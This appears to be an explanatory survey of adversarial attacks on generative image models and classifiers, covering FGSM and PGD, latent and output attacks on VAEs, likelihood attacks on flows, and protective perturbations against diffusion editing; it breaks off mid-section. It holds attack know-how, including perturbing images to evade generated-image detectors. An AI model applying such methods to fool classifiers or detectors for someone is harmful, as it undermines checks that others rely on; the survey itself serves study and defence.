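# Adversarial robustness of generative models and of classifiers trained on their output: what testing with one attack can and cannot show

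## What does it mean for a generative model, or a classifier trained on its output, to be robust?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone slightly changes its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each image a label such as "frog" or "truck". For example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon.

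A generative model produces new images, text or sound resembling its training data. An attacker can alter the model's input so that it produces the wrong image. Researchers also train classifiers on generated images, and those classifiers need to be tested against attacks too. In both cases, the usual test is to run an attack and see whether it succeeds, which leaves open how much researchers can conclude when it fails.

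### Threat models and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x, chosen so that a model fails on x + δ. Before starting, a tester has to specify a threat model, which defines "small" and "fail" and states how much the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

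For images, the capability part is usually a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed, measured in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set the budgets that most later work uses. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the budgets for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The ℓ∞ budget for the larger photographs of ImageNet is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

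The two CIFAR-10 budgets permit quite different perturbations, and neither set contains the other. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. An ℓ∞ attacker may change every one of them by 8/255, about 3% of the range, which produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An ℓ2 attacker may instead change a single colour value by half the full range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

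Both budgets assume that a perturbation this small leaves the true label unchanged, which is mostly right. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, however, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images perturbed within the 8/255 budget to fool a robust classifier. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of adversarial images. A classifier with a perfect score would disagree with people on those images. An older objection is that real attackers have no reason to respect a norm. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the norms, arguing that a model that fails under these narrow rules will almost certainly fail under realistic ones.

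A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and therefore its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US standards agency NIST, adds a gray-box range between the two, which includes, for instance, an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is often unrealistic, but testers assume it because they want the worst case. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

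### Searching within the threat model: FGSM and PGD

A threat model states what is allowed. An attack is one procedure for finding a harmful perturbation among the allowed ones. People run the two together easily ("robust to PGD", "robust at 8/255"), and a good deal of confusion in this field comes from doing so. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the distinction its standard mathematical form. Let S be the set of allowed perturbations, and let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a model with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability. The attacker's problem is

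max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The threat model fixes S. An attack attempts the maximisation but may stop well short of the maximum. If it finds a δ in S that changes the label, the model is not robust at that input, but if it finds none, such a δ may still exist. A perturbation that exceeds the stated budget lies outside S. Carlini and colleagues insist that such a perturbation, however instructive, does not break a defence that claimed robustness only within S.

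The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes a single attempt. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

An image has three pixels, x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.7). A classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and labels the image "cat" if s is positive and "dog" otherwise. It assigns "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Here s = 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, so the label is "cat", with a probability of 62%. If that label is correct, the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, has a gradient with respect to x of about (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), with signs (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, FGSM gives x′ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). The new score is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.6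 = −0.1, so the label changes to "dog".

There are eight ways to move all three pixels by exactly 0.1, and only this one changes the answer, so random noise would probably have missed it. The result also depends on the norm. With a budget of 0.1 in ℓ2, an attacker could lower the score by at most 0.1 × √14, about 0.37, and the classifier would still answer "cat".

In a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the worst perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget exactly, lowering the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by at most ε. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why imperceptible changes can do so much damage in large images. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

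Deep networks are not linear, and a gradient measured at x can be a poor guide to the loss at a distance ε from it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM's inventors designed it to be fast rather than optimal. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, measuring the gradient afresh each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

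The projection Π brings the result back inside the perturbation budget. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random point in the allowed set, and a tester can restart it as many times as computing resources allow. Bartoldson and colleagues use 10 steps of size 2/255 to perturb training images and 40 steps for much of their testing.

To test how well PGD maximises the loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD maximises the loss well on the networks they trained. They acknowledged that it does not rule out isolated perturbations that are far worse and that gradient steps rarely reach. It also does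 not apply to a model whose gradients are misleading.

### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. The worst perturbation is chosen separately for each image, and an image counts as an error if even one δ, out of a vast number, causes a wrong label.

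Random testing cannot replace adversarial testing. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an adversary searches for it deliberately. The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy can be large. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary accuracy is close to 100%, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier reached 74% robust accuracy at 8/255, as estimated by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

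Nearly every reported figure for robust accuracy is an estimate. Computing the exact value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Testers instead report accuracy against the attacks they ran, and the true robust accuracy can only be the same or lower.

### How generative models make images

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over latent representations, which are short lists of numbers. The decoder turns a latent representation z, drawn from that distribution, back into an image. Training makes the reconstruction more like the original while keeping the encoder's distributions close to a simple fixed one, usually a standard Gaussian. To make a new image, the user draws z from the fixed distribution and decodes it.

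A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The two train against each other, and afterwards only the generator is needed. A plain GAN has no encoder, so it takes no image as input, and it cannot compute how probable a given image is.

Normalizing flows do offer one. A flow is a chain of invertible transformations f that carries random noise z to an image x, and running the chain backwards recovers the exact z behind any image. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, give the resulting formula for the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the image is under the model:

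log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det ∂f/∂z|.

The last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around z.

Diffusion models are what *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the driving force behind today's leading generators. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the idea as a pair of processes running in opposite directions. The forward process has nothing to learn: it adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image x₀ at each step t,

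xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ηₜ,

where ηₜ is fresh noise and βₜ sets the amount. *Weighted Support Points from Random Measures* (2025) gives the typical schedule, in which βₜ climbs from 0.0001 to 0.02, and also the shortcut that jumps straight to any step:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η,

with ᾱₜ the product of all the factors (1 − β) up to step t. After 1,000 steps on this schedule the weight on the original image is about 0.006, so practically only noise remains. The reverse process is the learned part. A network trains on noised images to undo the steps, and generation starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again until an image emerges. A pixel-space diffusion model does all this on the pixels themselves. A latent diffusion model works on an encoder's compressed representation and decodes the result at the end.

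### Which object is under test, and what counts as failure

Papers about robustness and generative models test several different objects. Some attack the generator itself, through a text prompt or an image that it encodes or edits. Others attack a classifier trained on generated images, in which case the generator affects the result only through the classifier's weights. Others attack a detector, which is a classifier that recognises generated images. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026), for instance, considers a malicious model owner who perturbs the model's images to evade detection. Still others attack a system in which a generative model cleans each input before passing it to an ordinary classifier, a defence known as purification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an early example, Defense-GAN, which uses a GAN to remove perturbations.

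Robust accuracy applies directly to classifiers and detectors, with or without purification, because they have correct answers, but a generator has no correct label. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* that any change to a VAE's input changes the reconstruction somewhat, and nothing corresponds to the jump from one class to another. Even an unperturbed image gives varying reconstructions, because the encoder's output is random. They therefore call a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if the perturbed input's reconstruction is more likely than not to land within a distance r of the unperturbed input's reconstruction. The tester picks r, so if a perturbation typically moves the reconstruction by a distance of 3, the VAE passes at r = 4 and fails at r = 2.

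Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, define a successful attack by the meaning of the output. In their scenario, two people exchange compressed pictures through a shared VAE. The sender picks what looks like a picture of a kitten, but the receiver's decoder produces the attacker's image instead, such as a request for money. The attack succeeds if an outside judge, in practice a person or a separate classifier, assigns the output to the class the attacker wanted. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, also use an untargeted attack, which moves the reconstruction as far as possible.

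The same attack can succeed by one of these criteria and fail by another. Kos and colleagues mention that another team attacked a VAE's output directly and only made the reconstructions blurrier, while their own apparently similar attack worked very well. Blurring the reconstruction is a failure if the target image has to appear, but it may well be a success if the criterion is distance from the original reconstruction.

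A generative model can also fail by assigning misleading likelihoods. Pope and colleagues took a frog photograph to which a flow had assigned a negative log-likelihood of 1.6, where lower numbers mean more probable images, and perturbed it within an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The score rose to 150, though the picture still looked like a frog. They also perturbed an image of noise until it scored 4.2, close to the score of the original frog. These attacks don't change the images the flow generates, but they matter to someone who uses likelihood to flag abnormal medical scans. The test doesn't apply to a plain GAN, which doesn't compute likelihoods. Condessa and Kolter (2020), in *Provably robust deep generative models*, count only a drastic drop in likelihood as a successful attack, so a model could meet their criterion for robustness and still rate the perturbed noise as probable.

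Tests of diffusion models often measure how much a perturbation degrades an edit, by comparing the edited version of the perturbed photograph with that of the clean one. The attacker can also perturb a text prompt. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that changing five characters of a prompt was enough to substantially change the images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model. A budget counted in characters cannot be converted into an ℓ∞ distance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey on robots and other embodied systems, concludes more generally that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or objectives. For example, a 90% success rate at making a VAE output a chosen image measures something different from a 90% success rate at degrading an edit, even if both attacks used PGD at 8/255.

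## How are variational autoencoders and similar models attacked?

Researchers began attacking generative models in 2016 and 2017, starting with autoencoders, which take an input image that an attacker can perturb. The models were small by today's standards, and the images were mostly of handwritten digits, house numbers and faces. The experiments are still useful because several teams ran more than one attack on the same model, and the attacks often gave different estimates of its robustness.

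### Three attacks on one model

In the compression scenario of Kos and colleagues, the attacker has a copy of the shared VAE but cannot tamper with the latent vector in transit. The attacker can only supply the sender with a modified image x*. The receiver may also decode the vector later. For example, if a surveillance system stores its video in this compressed form, someone who decodes the footage afterward could see a scene that the attacker chose.

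Most of the experiments use a VAE-GAN, which is a VAE whose decoder trains against a GAN's discriminator and therefore gives sharper reconstructions. All three attacks solve a problem of the same form:

minimise over x*: λ · ‖x − x*‖₂ + 𝓛(x*).

The first term keeps x* close to the original image x, the second is small when the attack succeeds, and λ sets their relative weight. The search determines the size of the perturbation, with no fixed budget ε, so two attacks with the same λ can produce perturbations of different sizes.

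The classifier attack starts by freezing the VAE-GAN and training a small classifier on its latent vectors. The attacker then perturbs the image until this classifier assigns the encoding to a target class yₜ:

𝓛_classifier = −log p_class(yₜ | enc(x*)).

This reduces the problem to fooling a classifier, for which many methods already existed. The decoder plays no part in the search.

The VAE-loss attack aims at the output. The attacker picks a target image xₜ and computes its reconstruction x̂ₜ once. The loss is the VAE's own training loss with one change: it measures the reconstruction error against the target instead of the input. The other term, which keeps the encoder's distribution q near the fixed Gaussian p, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

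𝓛_VAE = KL( q(z | x*) ‖ p(z) ) + H( x̂ₜ, x̂* ),

where H is the cross-entropy between the target's reconstruction and that of x*. Every step has to run the decoder and compute gradients through it, which makes this the slowest of the three attacks. It took 895 seconds to produce 1,000 perturbed house numbers, against 242 for the latent attack.

The latent attack ignores the output and matches the encodings instead:

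𝓛_latent = ‖ enc(xₜ) − enc(x*) ‖₂.

The decoder receives only the latent vector, so if the two encodings are nearly the same, the reconstructions should be too. The attacker can also replace enc(xₜ) with the average encoding of many images of the target class, which is useful when no single image has the desired look.

### Two success rates

To judge thousands of attempts automatically, Kos and colleagues reuse the attached classifier, but with a detour. They reconstruct x*, encode the reconstruction again, and classify that second encoding:

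ŷ = class( enc( dec( enc(x*) ) ) ).

With this feedback loop, the classifier labels what the receiver would see. One success rate is the share of attempts in which its prediction ŷ is the target class, and the other is the share in which ŷ is any wrong class.

The classifier attack shows why it matters to check the reconstructions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attached classifier labelled 98% of ordinary images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 0% for nine of the ten target digits and to 2% for the other. But many of the reconstructions did not turn into the target. When the target was a 4, none were classified as a 4 after the feedback loop, and most looked like 5s. Averaged over the nine source digits, about 76% were still classified as some wrong digit. The same attack on the same images was therefore almost perfect when judged by the classifier's accuracy,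 fairly good when any wrong reconstruction counted, and a complete failure when only the target counted. Kos and colleagues suspect that the classifier confidently labels latent vectors far from anything in the training data, from which the decoder cannot make a plausible picture.

### The same target, 85 successes or 5

Kos and colleagues compared the latent attack and the VAE-loss attack against a VAE-GAN on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both attacks had the same target, a single image of a zero. Judged by eye, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros under the latent attack, but only about 5 of 100 could pass for a zero under the VAE-loss attack. A tester who had run only the VAE-loss attack would have concluded that the model was quite hard to attack.

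On SVHN, the latent attack used larger perturbations than the VAE-loss attack, with a mean Euclidean length of 2.80 compared with 2.36. Some of its inputs had also changed visibly. Of twelve examples that the paper displays, two already looked like zeros before the model processed them, and two more were ambiguous. A perturbation about a fifth longer seems unlikely to explain such a large gap between the attacks' results, though only a test at equal length would settle the question. The automatic rates are also higher for the latent attack. For a target of zero, they range from 48% to 71% across the source digits, compared with 0% to 6% for the VAE-loss attack.

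Kos and colleagues report that the two attacks did equally well on MNIST. Their tables for the two attacks agree to the last decimal in all ninety pairs of source and target digits. They attribute this to the shared target image, but two different losses are very unlikely to produce identical results, and a copying error seems more likely. Another table gives separate figures for the VAE-loss attack, which are also high, so a rough tie is still believable.

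On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the VAE-loss attack instead gave better results than the latent attack, with slightly smaller perturbations.

An attack's success depends on how hard it searches as well as on the loss it uses. Kos and colleagues also combined the VAE loss with FGSM, a single-step method, and tried only to produce any wrong digit. Among 100 MNIST images, no VAE reconstruction changed class, and only two VAE-GAN reconstructions did. With 1,000 steps of optimisation, the same loss usually produced the exact digit the attacker wanted.

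### Latent attacks and output attacks on other models

At almost the same time, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, developed their own latent attack. Theirs is the team whose attempt on the output only blurred the reconstructions. Since a VAE's encoder outputs a distribution, they compare distributions by KL divergence and not by plain distance. For one latent coordinate, with means μₐ and μₜ and standard deviations σₐ and σₜ for the perturbed and the target image, it is

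KL = ln(σₜ/σₐ) + (σₐ² + (μₐ − μₜ)²) / (2σₜ²) − ½.

Suppose the means differ by 0.5 and the two standard deviations are equal. The divergence is 0.125 if both standard deviations are 1, and 12.5 if both are 0.1. The attack therefore concentrates on the coordinates where the encoder's standard deviation is smallest, whereas the plain distance used by Kos and colleagues weights all coordinates equally.

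Tabacof and colleagues found autoencoders much harder to attack than classifiers. Perturbations small enough to fool a classifier left the reconstructions practically unchanged. Across 25 pairs of images and 100 settings of the trade-off between input change and closeness to the target, the reconstruction approached the target roughly in proportion to the input change, until it could get no closer. The researchers had hoped to see a sudden collapse, but this appeared only in classifiers, after the last layer had converted their raw scores into probabilities. The raw scores themselves followed the same roughly linear pattern. Part of the apparent robustness of autoencoders may therefore come from having no threshold for the output to cross.

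Without a threshold there is no obvious success rate either. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) instead measured the area under a curve. For each pair of images, they ran the attack at 51 settings and plotted the output's distance from the target against the amount of change to the input. Both axes are scaled from 0 to 1, and the area is near 1 if the attacker gains almost nothing. They ran a latent attack and an output attack on each model. One of the models was DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds an image over several steps and can use an attention mechanism to work on one patch at a time. The table gives the areas multiplied by 100 and averaged over MNIST, SVHN and CelebA. Higher numbers mean more resistance.

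| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, with attention | 95 | 47 |

DRAW without attention is three times as resistant as a plain VAE when tested with the latent attack alone, but no more resistant when tested with the output attack. DRAW with attention is still more resistant than the VAE under the output attack, but by a much smaller margin. The output attack is therefore the stronger one against DRAW, whereas the latent attack was by far the stronger on SVHN. This may be because DRAW represents an image as a sequence of latent vectors. If many different sequences decode to similar images, the attacker doesn't need to match every vector in the target's sequence. Testers cannot tell from results on one autoencoder which attack to run on another.

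### Attacks on the decoder's input, on GANs and on flows

The attacks so far perturb the image and leave the latent vector to the encoder. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, consider an attacker who can interfere with the transmission itself. This is exactly what the compression scenario ruled out. The attacker replaces the latent vector z₀ with a nearby one that changes the decoded picture as much as possible:

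max over z with ‖z − z₀‖₂ ≤ ε of D( dec(z), dec(z₀) ),

where D is the mean squared difference between the two pictures. In a targeted version, the attacker tries to make the decoder output an all-black image. Lu and Chen assume only that the attacker can see the decoder's output, but they solve the problem with PGD, which needs gradients, so in practice the tests are white-box.

Reconstructions of digits, clothing and faces got steadily worse as ε grew. A distance of 1 between latent vectors has no fixed meaning in pixels, so it helps to compare the budgets with the typical length of a latent vector. A vector drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions has a length of about √d. The largest budget for MNIST, 1 in a ten-dimensional latent space, is about a third of that length. For CelebA, the largest budget is 2 in 128 dimensions, or about 18%.

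Lu and Chen also report that deterministic autoencoders, whose encoder outputs a single vector instead of a distribution, resist these attacks better than VAEs do. However, their search was coarse. They ran PGD for ten steps of size 1 in every coordinate, so in ten dimensions a single step has a length of about 3.2, which exceeds even the largest budget. The damage they found is real because the attacks succeeded even with this coarse search. Their ranking of the models is less certain, because a finer search might help the attacker more against one kind than the other.

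An attacker can reach a plain GAN only through the random vector z, its only input. The same formula applies with the generator in place of the decoder, although Lu and Chen tested only autoencoders. The threat is also narrower, because the software that runs a GAN normally draws z itself and an attacker would have to control that draw. The closest evidence on GAN-style training comes from work on VAE-GANs, which train the decoder with a discriminator but still have an encoder.

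For normalizing flows, the attacker can target the likelihood directly, without choosing between a latent loss and an output loss. The attacker minimises or maximises log p(x + δ) within the budget, as Pope and colleagues did with their frog and their noise image. A toy flow shows why a small change can have a large effect. Suppose one pixel hardly varies in the training images, so the flow sets x = 0.5 + 0.01 · z for it, with z drawn from a standard Gaussian. Moving the pixel from 0.5 by 8/255, about 0.031, moves z from 0 to about 3.1. The term log p(z) falls by 3.1²/2, or about 4.9, and the other term in the flow's formula stays the same. Changing a hundred such pixels this way lowers the log-likelihood by about 490, but the image looks the same to a person. Equally small changes that move pixels back towards 0.5 raise the log-likelihood.

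### Defences, and the attacks behind them

In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) attribute the weakness of VAEs to encodings that work like a lookup table, in which neighbouring latent vectors can represent unrelated pictures. Their first remedy adds a training penalty on the total correlation, a measure of how strongly the latent coordinates depend on one another. The penalty makes the encodings noisier and more overlapping, so neighbours must decode to similar pictures, but it also makes the reconstructions worse. Their second model, the Seatbelt-VAE, recovers much of the lost quality by stacking several layers of latent variables and passing all of them to the decoder.

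They tested these models more broadly than was usual, using one output attack and two latent attacks that measure distance differently. They ran each attack on 500 combinations of image pair and trade-off setting per model, and the Seatbelt-VAE did best under all three. They also attacked classifiers that take the VAE's latent vectors as input. On SVHN, accuracy fell by 57 percentage points to 15% with a plain VAE, and by 21 points to 57% with a Seatbelt-VAE. However, this attack only pushed the encoding towards that of an image with a different label. It did not use the classifier's gradients, and an attack that did might well reduce accuracy further.

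The benefit of the total-correlation penalty alone did not appear in a different test. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, trained single-layer VAEs with the penalty on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They attacked them with 50 steps of PGD, which pushed the encoding as far as possible from the original instead of towards a target. They then scored the similarity of the reconstructions before and after the attack, with 1 meaning identical. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST, the plain VAE and the penalised one both scored 0.70. On Fashion-MNIST, the plain VAE did slightly better, with 0.59 against 0.52. The two papers used different datasets as well as different attacks, and this comparison did not include the Seatbelt-VAE, so the results do not refute the earlier paper, but they suggest that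 the benefit of the penalty alone depends on the test.

*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) also proposes a defence based on training. It continues training an existing VAE on perturbed images, with an extra term that keeps the encodings near their original positions. The paper reports gains in both robustness and image quality, including for the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion.

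Kuzina and colleagues leave the trained model alone and correct the latent vector instead. A perturbed picture of a 4 still looks like a 4, so the latent vectors that explain it best should be those of a 4, even if the encoder has put it somewhere else. After encoding the perturbed image xᵃ, the defender takes several hundred or more random steps with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that uses gradients to reach probable regions. The steps favour low values of

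U(z) = −ln p(xᵃ | z) − ln p(z),

that is, latent vectors that decode to something like xᵃ and are probable to begin with. On a coloured version of MNIST, the similarity score rose from 0.36 to 0.96 at a budget of 0.1.

The correction is slow for NVAE, a deep VAE with many layers of latent variables, where 1,000 steps raise the time per face image from 0.4 to 63 seconds. The similarity score also greatly overstates how much the correction helps a classifier that takes the latent vectors as input. On the coloured digits, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose only from 4% to 16%, while its accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 100% to 42%.

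In these experiments the attacker attacked only the encoder and knew nothing of the correction. Kuzina and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence being tested, by including the random steps in the attacker's objective. It mostly failed. The steps take a different path each time, so the attacker's gradient keeps changing. At very large budgets the attacker succeeded by redrawing the digit, for instance turning a 4 into a 0. The failure at small budgets is weak evidence of robustness, because a noisy gradient can stop an attack even when a harmful perturbation exists. Kuzina and colleagues acknowledge that they used only PGD and that more sophisticated adaptive methods were available.

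### Stronger attacks on the same models

Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that the usual attacks overstate the robustness of autoencoders, even those with no defence. To attack the output, a tester has to propagate the gradient back through every layer of the decoder and the encoder. Each layer multiplies the gradient by a matrix, and some of these matrices shrink it almost to zero in certain directions, so after several such layers hardly any of it reaches the image. A tiny gradient means that very small changes to the image barely affect the output. But an attacker can make larger changes, and a tiny gradient gives little indication of which of those would do harm.

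Their remedy is to multiply two distances. Let δ_z be the distance between the perturbed and the original encoding, and δ_x the distance between the two reconstructions. The attacker maximises δ_z · δ_x, whose gradient is

δ_z · ∇δ_x + δ_x · ∇δ_z.

If ∇δ_x vanishes in the decoder, the second term still gives a direction, and δ_x makes that term larger when the reconstruction is already changing. The encoder may contain bad layers too, so the full method, GRILL, sums the distances after every intermediate layer before multiplying by δ_x. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of an ordinary latent attack.

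Ramanaik and colleagues used their attack, GRILL, to look for a single perturbation that damages the reconstructions of a whole test set. On NVAE, where many layers shrink the gradient badly, GRILL distorted the output 38% to 57% more than the strongest earlier attack at the same budget. On DiffAE, an autoencoder with a diffusion model as its decoder, the gain was 14% to 16%. GRILL did no better than the older attacks on two models whose layers shrink the gradient less. This is what one would expect if vanishing gradients weakened the older attacks, although GRILL also gained up to 13% on a third model of this kind.

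They then repeated the test with the Monte Carlo correction on and included in the attacker's objective. GRILL produced up to 102% more distortion than the strongest earlier attack on NVAE, and up to 78% more on a β-VAE, a VAE with a heavier KL term. Kuzina and colleagues' failed adaptive attack had therefore made the defence look stronger than it was. The defence still reduced distortion, but other attacks might cause more than GRILL did. Decoding takes a lot of computation on NVAE and DiffAE, so the team compared GRILL only with latent attacks on those two models and never ran a plain output attack, the kind that did the most damage to DRAW.

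## How are diffusion models attacked, and why does the result depend on the part attacked?

Researchers develop most attacks on image-editing diffusion models to protect images. Someone with such a model can turn a stranger's portrait from the internet into a convincing fake, or train the model on a few of an artist's paintings and produce more in the same style. To prevent this, artists and photographers can add a small perturbation to an image before publishing it, so that the model produces a spoiled picture. This makes the image's owner the attacker in the technical sense. The owner has to choose the perturbation without knowing which model, prompt or editing method other people will use.

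The usual test case is SDEdit, a simple editing method. It adds noise to a photograph up to some step t of the forward process and then runs the reverse process from there, often with a text prompt that describes the desired result. The larger t is, the more the edit can differ from the original.

### Raising the noise-prediction error

During training, a diffusion model's network (the denoiser) receives a noised image and predicts the noise η in it. In a latent diffusion model, the noise is added to the encoding of the image. The loss is the average squared error of the prediction:

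L(x) = average over t and η of ‖ η̂(zₜ, t) − η ‖², where zₜ = √ᾱₜ · enc(x) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η

and η̂ is the network's prediction. Training changes the weights to lower this loss. AdvDM, one of the first protection methods, leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise it, using PGD:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ)) ).

Here k counts the PGD steps, α is the step size, and Π again clips the result to the budget ε. On a pixel-space model the attack is the same, except that x replaces enc(x). The attack draws t and the noise at random for each PGD step, because averaging over all their possible values would take far too long.

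Each step is still expensive, because the gradient has to pass through the denoiser. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, found a shortcut. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the prediction error, the derivative of the denoiser's output with respect to its input, and the derivative of zₜ with respect to the image. They simply leave out the denoiser's derivative:

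∇ₓL ≈ average over t and η of λ(t) · (η̂(zₜ, t) − η) · ∂zₜ/∂x,

where λ(t) is a weight for each step. This doubles the speed and halves the memory, and the protection works at least as well. That is odd if the attack is supposed to exploit a weakness of the denoiser, because the missing factor is the one that describes how the denoiser reacts to a changed input.

Xue and colleagues also tried lowering the loss instead of raising it. This made the perturbations harder to see and still protected the image by blurring the edits, even though one would expect a lower loss to help the model. So a large prediction error can't be the whole reason these attacks spoil edits.

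### Attacking the encoder

An attacker can also target the encoder without using the denoiser. A latent diffusion model uses a VAE's encoder, so the latent attack that Kos and colleagues used on VAEs also applies here, this time with a fixed budget. The attacker changes the image so that its encoding moves close to that of a target image, and the model starts its edit from there. One version of PhotoGuard, a tool for protecting photographs, works this way. According to *DIA* (2025), a paper on protecting images from editing, the artists' tool Glaze does something similar but uses a separate feature extractor in place of the model's encoder. Another tool, Mist, combines an encoder attack with the noise-prediction loss and uses a regular pattern as its target.

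PhotoGuard's second version computes gradients through the whole editing process. It can do more damage than the encoder attack, but its user has to know the editing procedure in advance and needs a lot of computation.

Xue and colleagues argue that even attacks on the noise-prediction loss succeed mainly by disturbing the encoder. They rescaled pixels and encodings to a comparable range, then used the ℓ∞ norm to measure how much AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist changed each. The encodings could change ten times as much as the pixels. When they passed protected images through the encoder and decoder without any denoising, the results showed the same blurring, odd colours or target patterns as the spoiled edits.

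Finally, they bypassed the encoder by applying PGD directly to the latent representation, with a budget nearly ten times the usual pixel budget. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well. This suggests that in a normal attack the denoiser still works, but the encoding it receives no longer represents the photograph.

The first two findings are good evidence that the encoder matters. The third is weaker evidence because it rests on the failure of a single attack. Xue and colleagues describe the denoiser's gradients as weak and unstable, and Ramanaik and colleagues made their attacks on some autoencoders much stronger by repairing weak gradients.

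### The same attack on latent and pixel-space models

If the encoder is the weak point, a diffusion model without one should be much harder to attack. Two of the same researchers tested this in Xue and Chen (2024), *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-Based Mimicry*. The latent models, which have an encoder, included Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and DiT-XL, which uses a different network architecture. The pixel-space models, which have no encoder, were Guided Diffusion, trained on ImageNet, and two stages of DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image system. The researchers used 500 ImageNet photographs to test Guided Diffusion, and 400 anime pictures, portraits, landscapes and artworks to test models trained on broader data.

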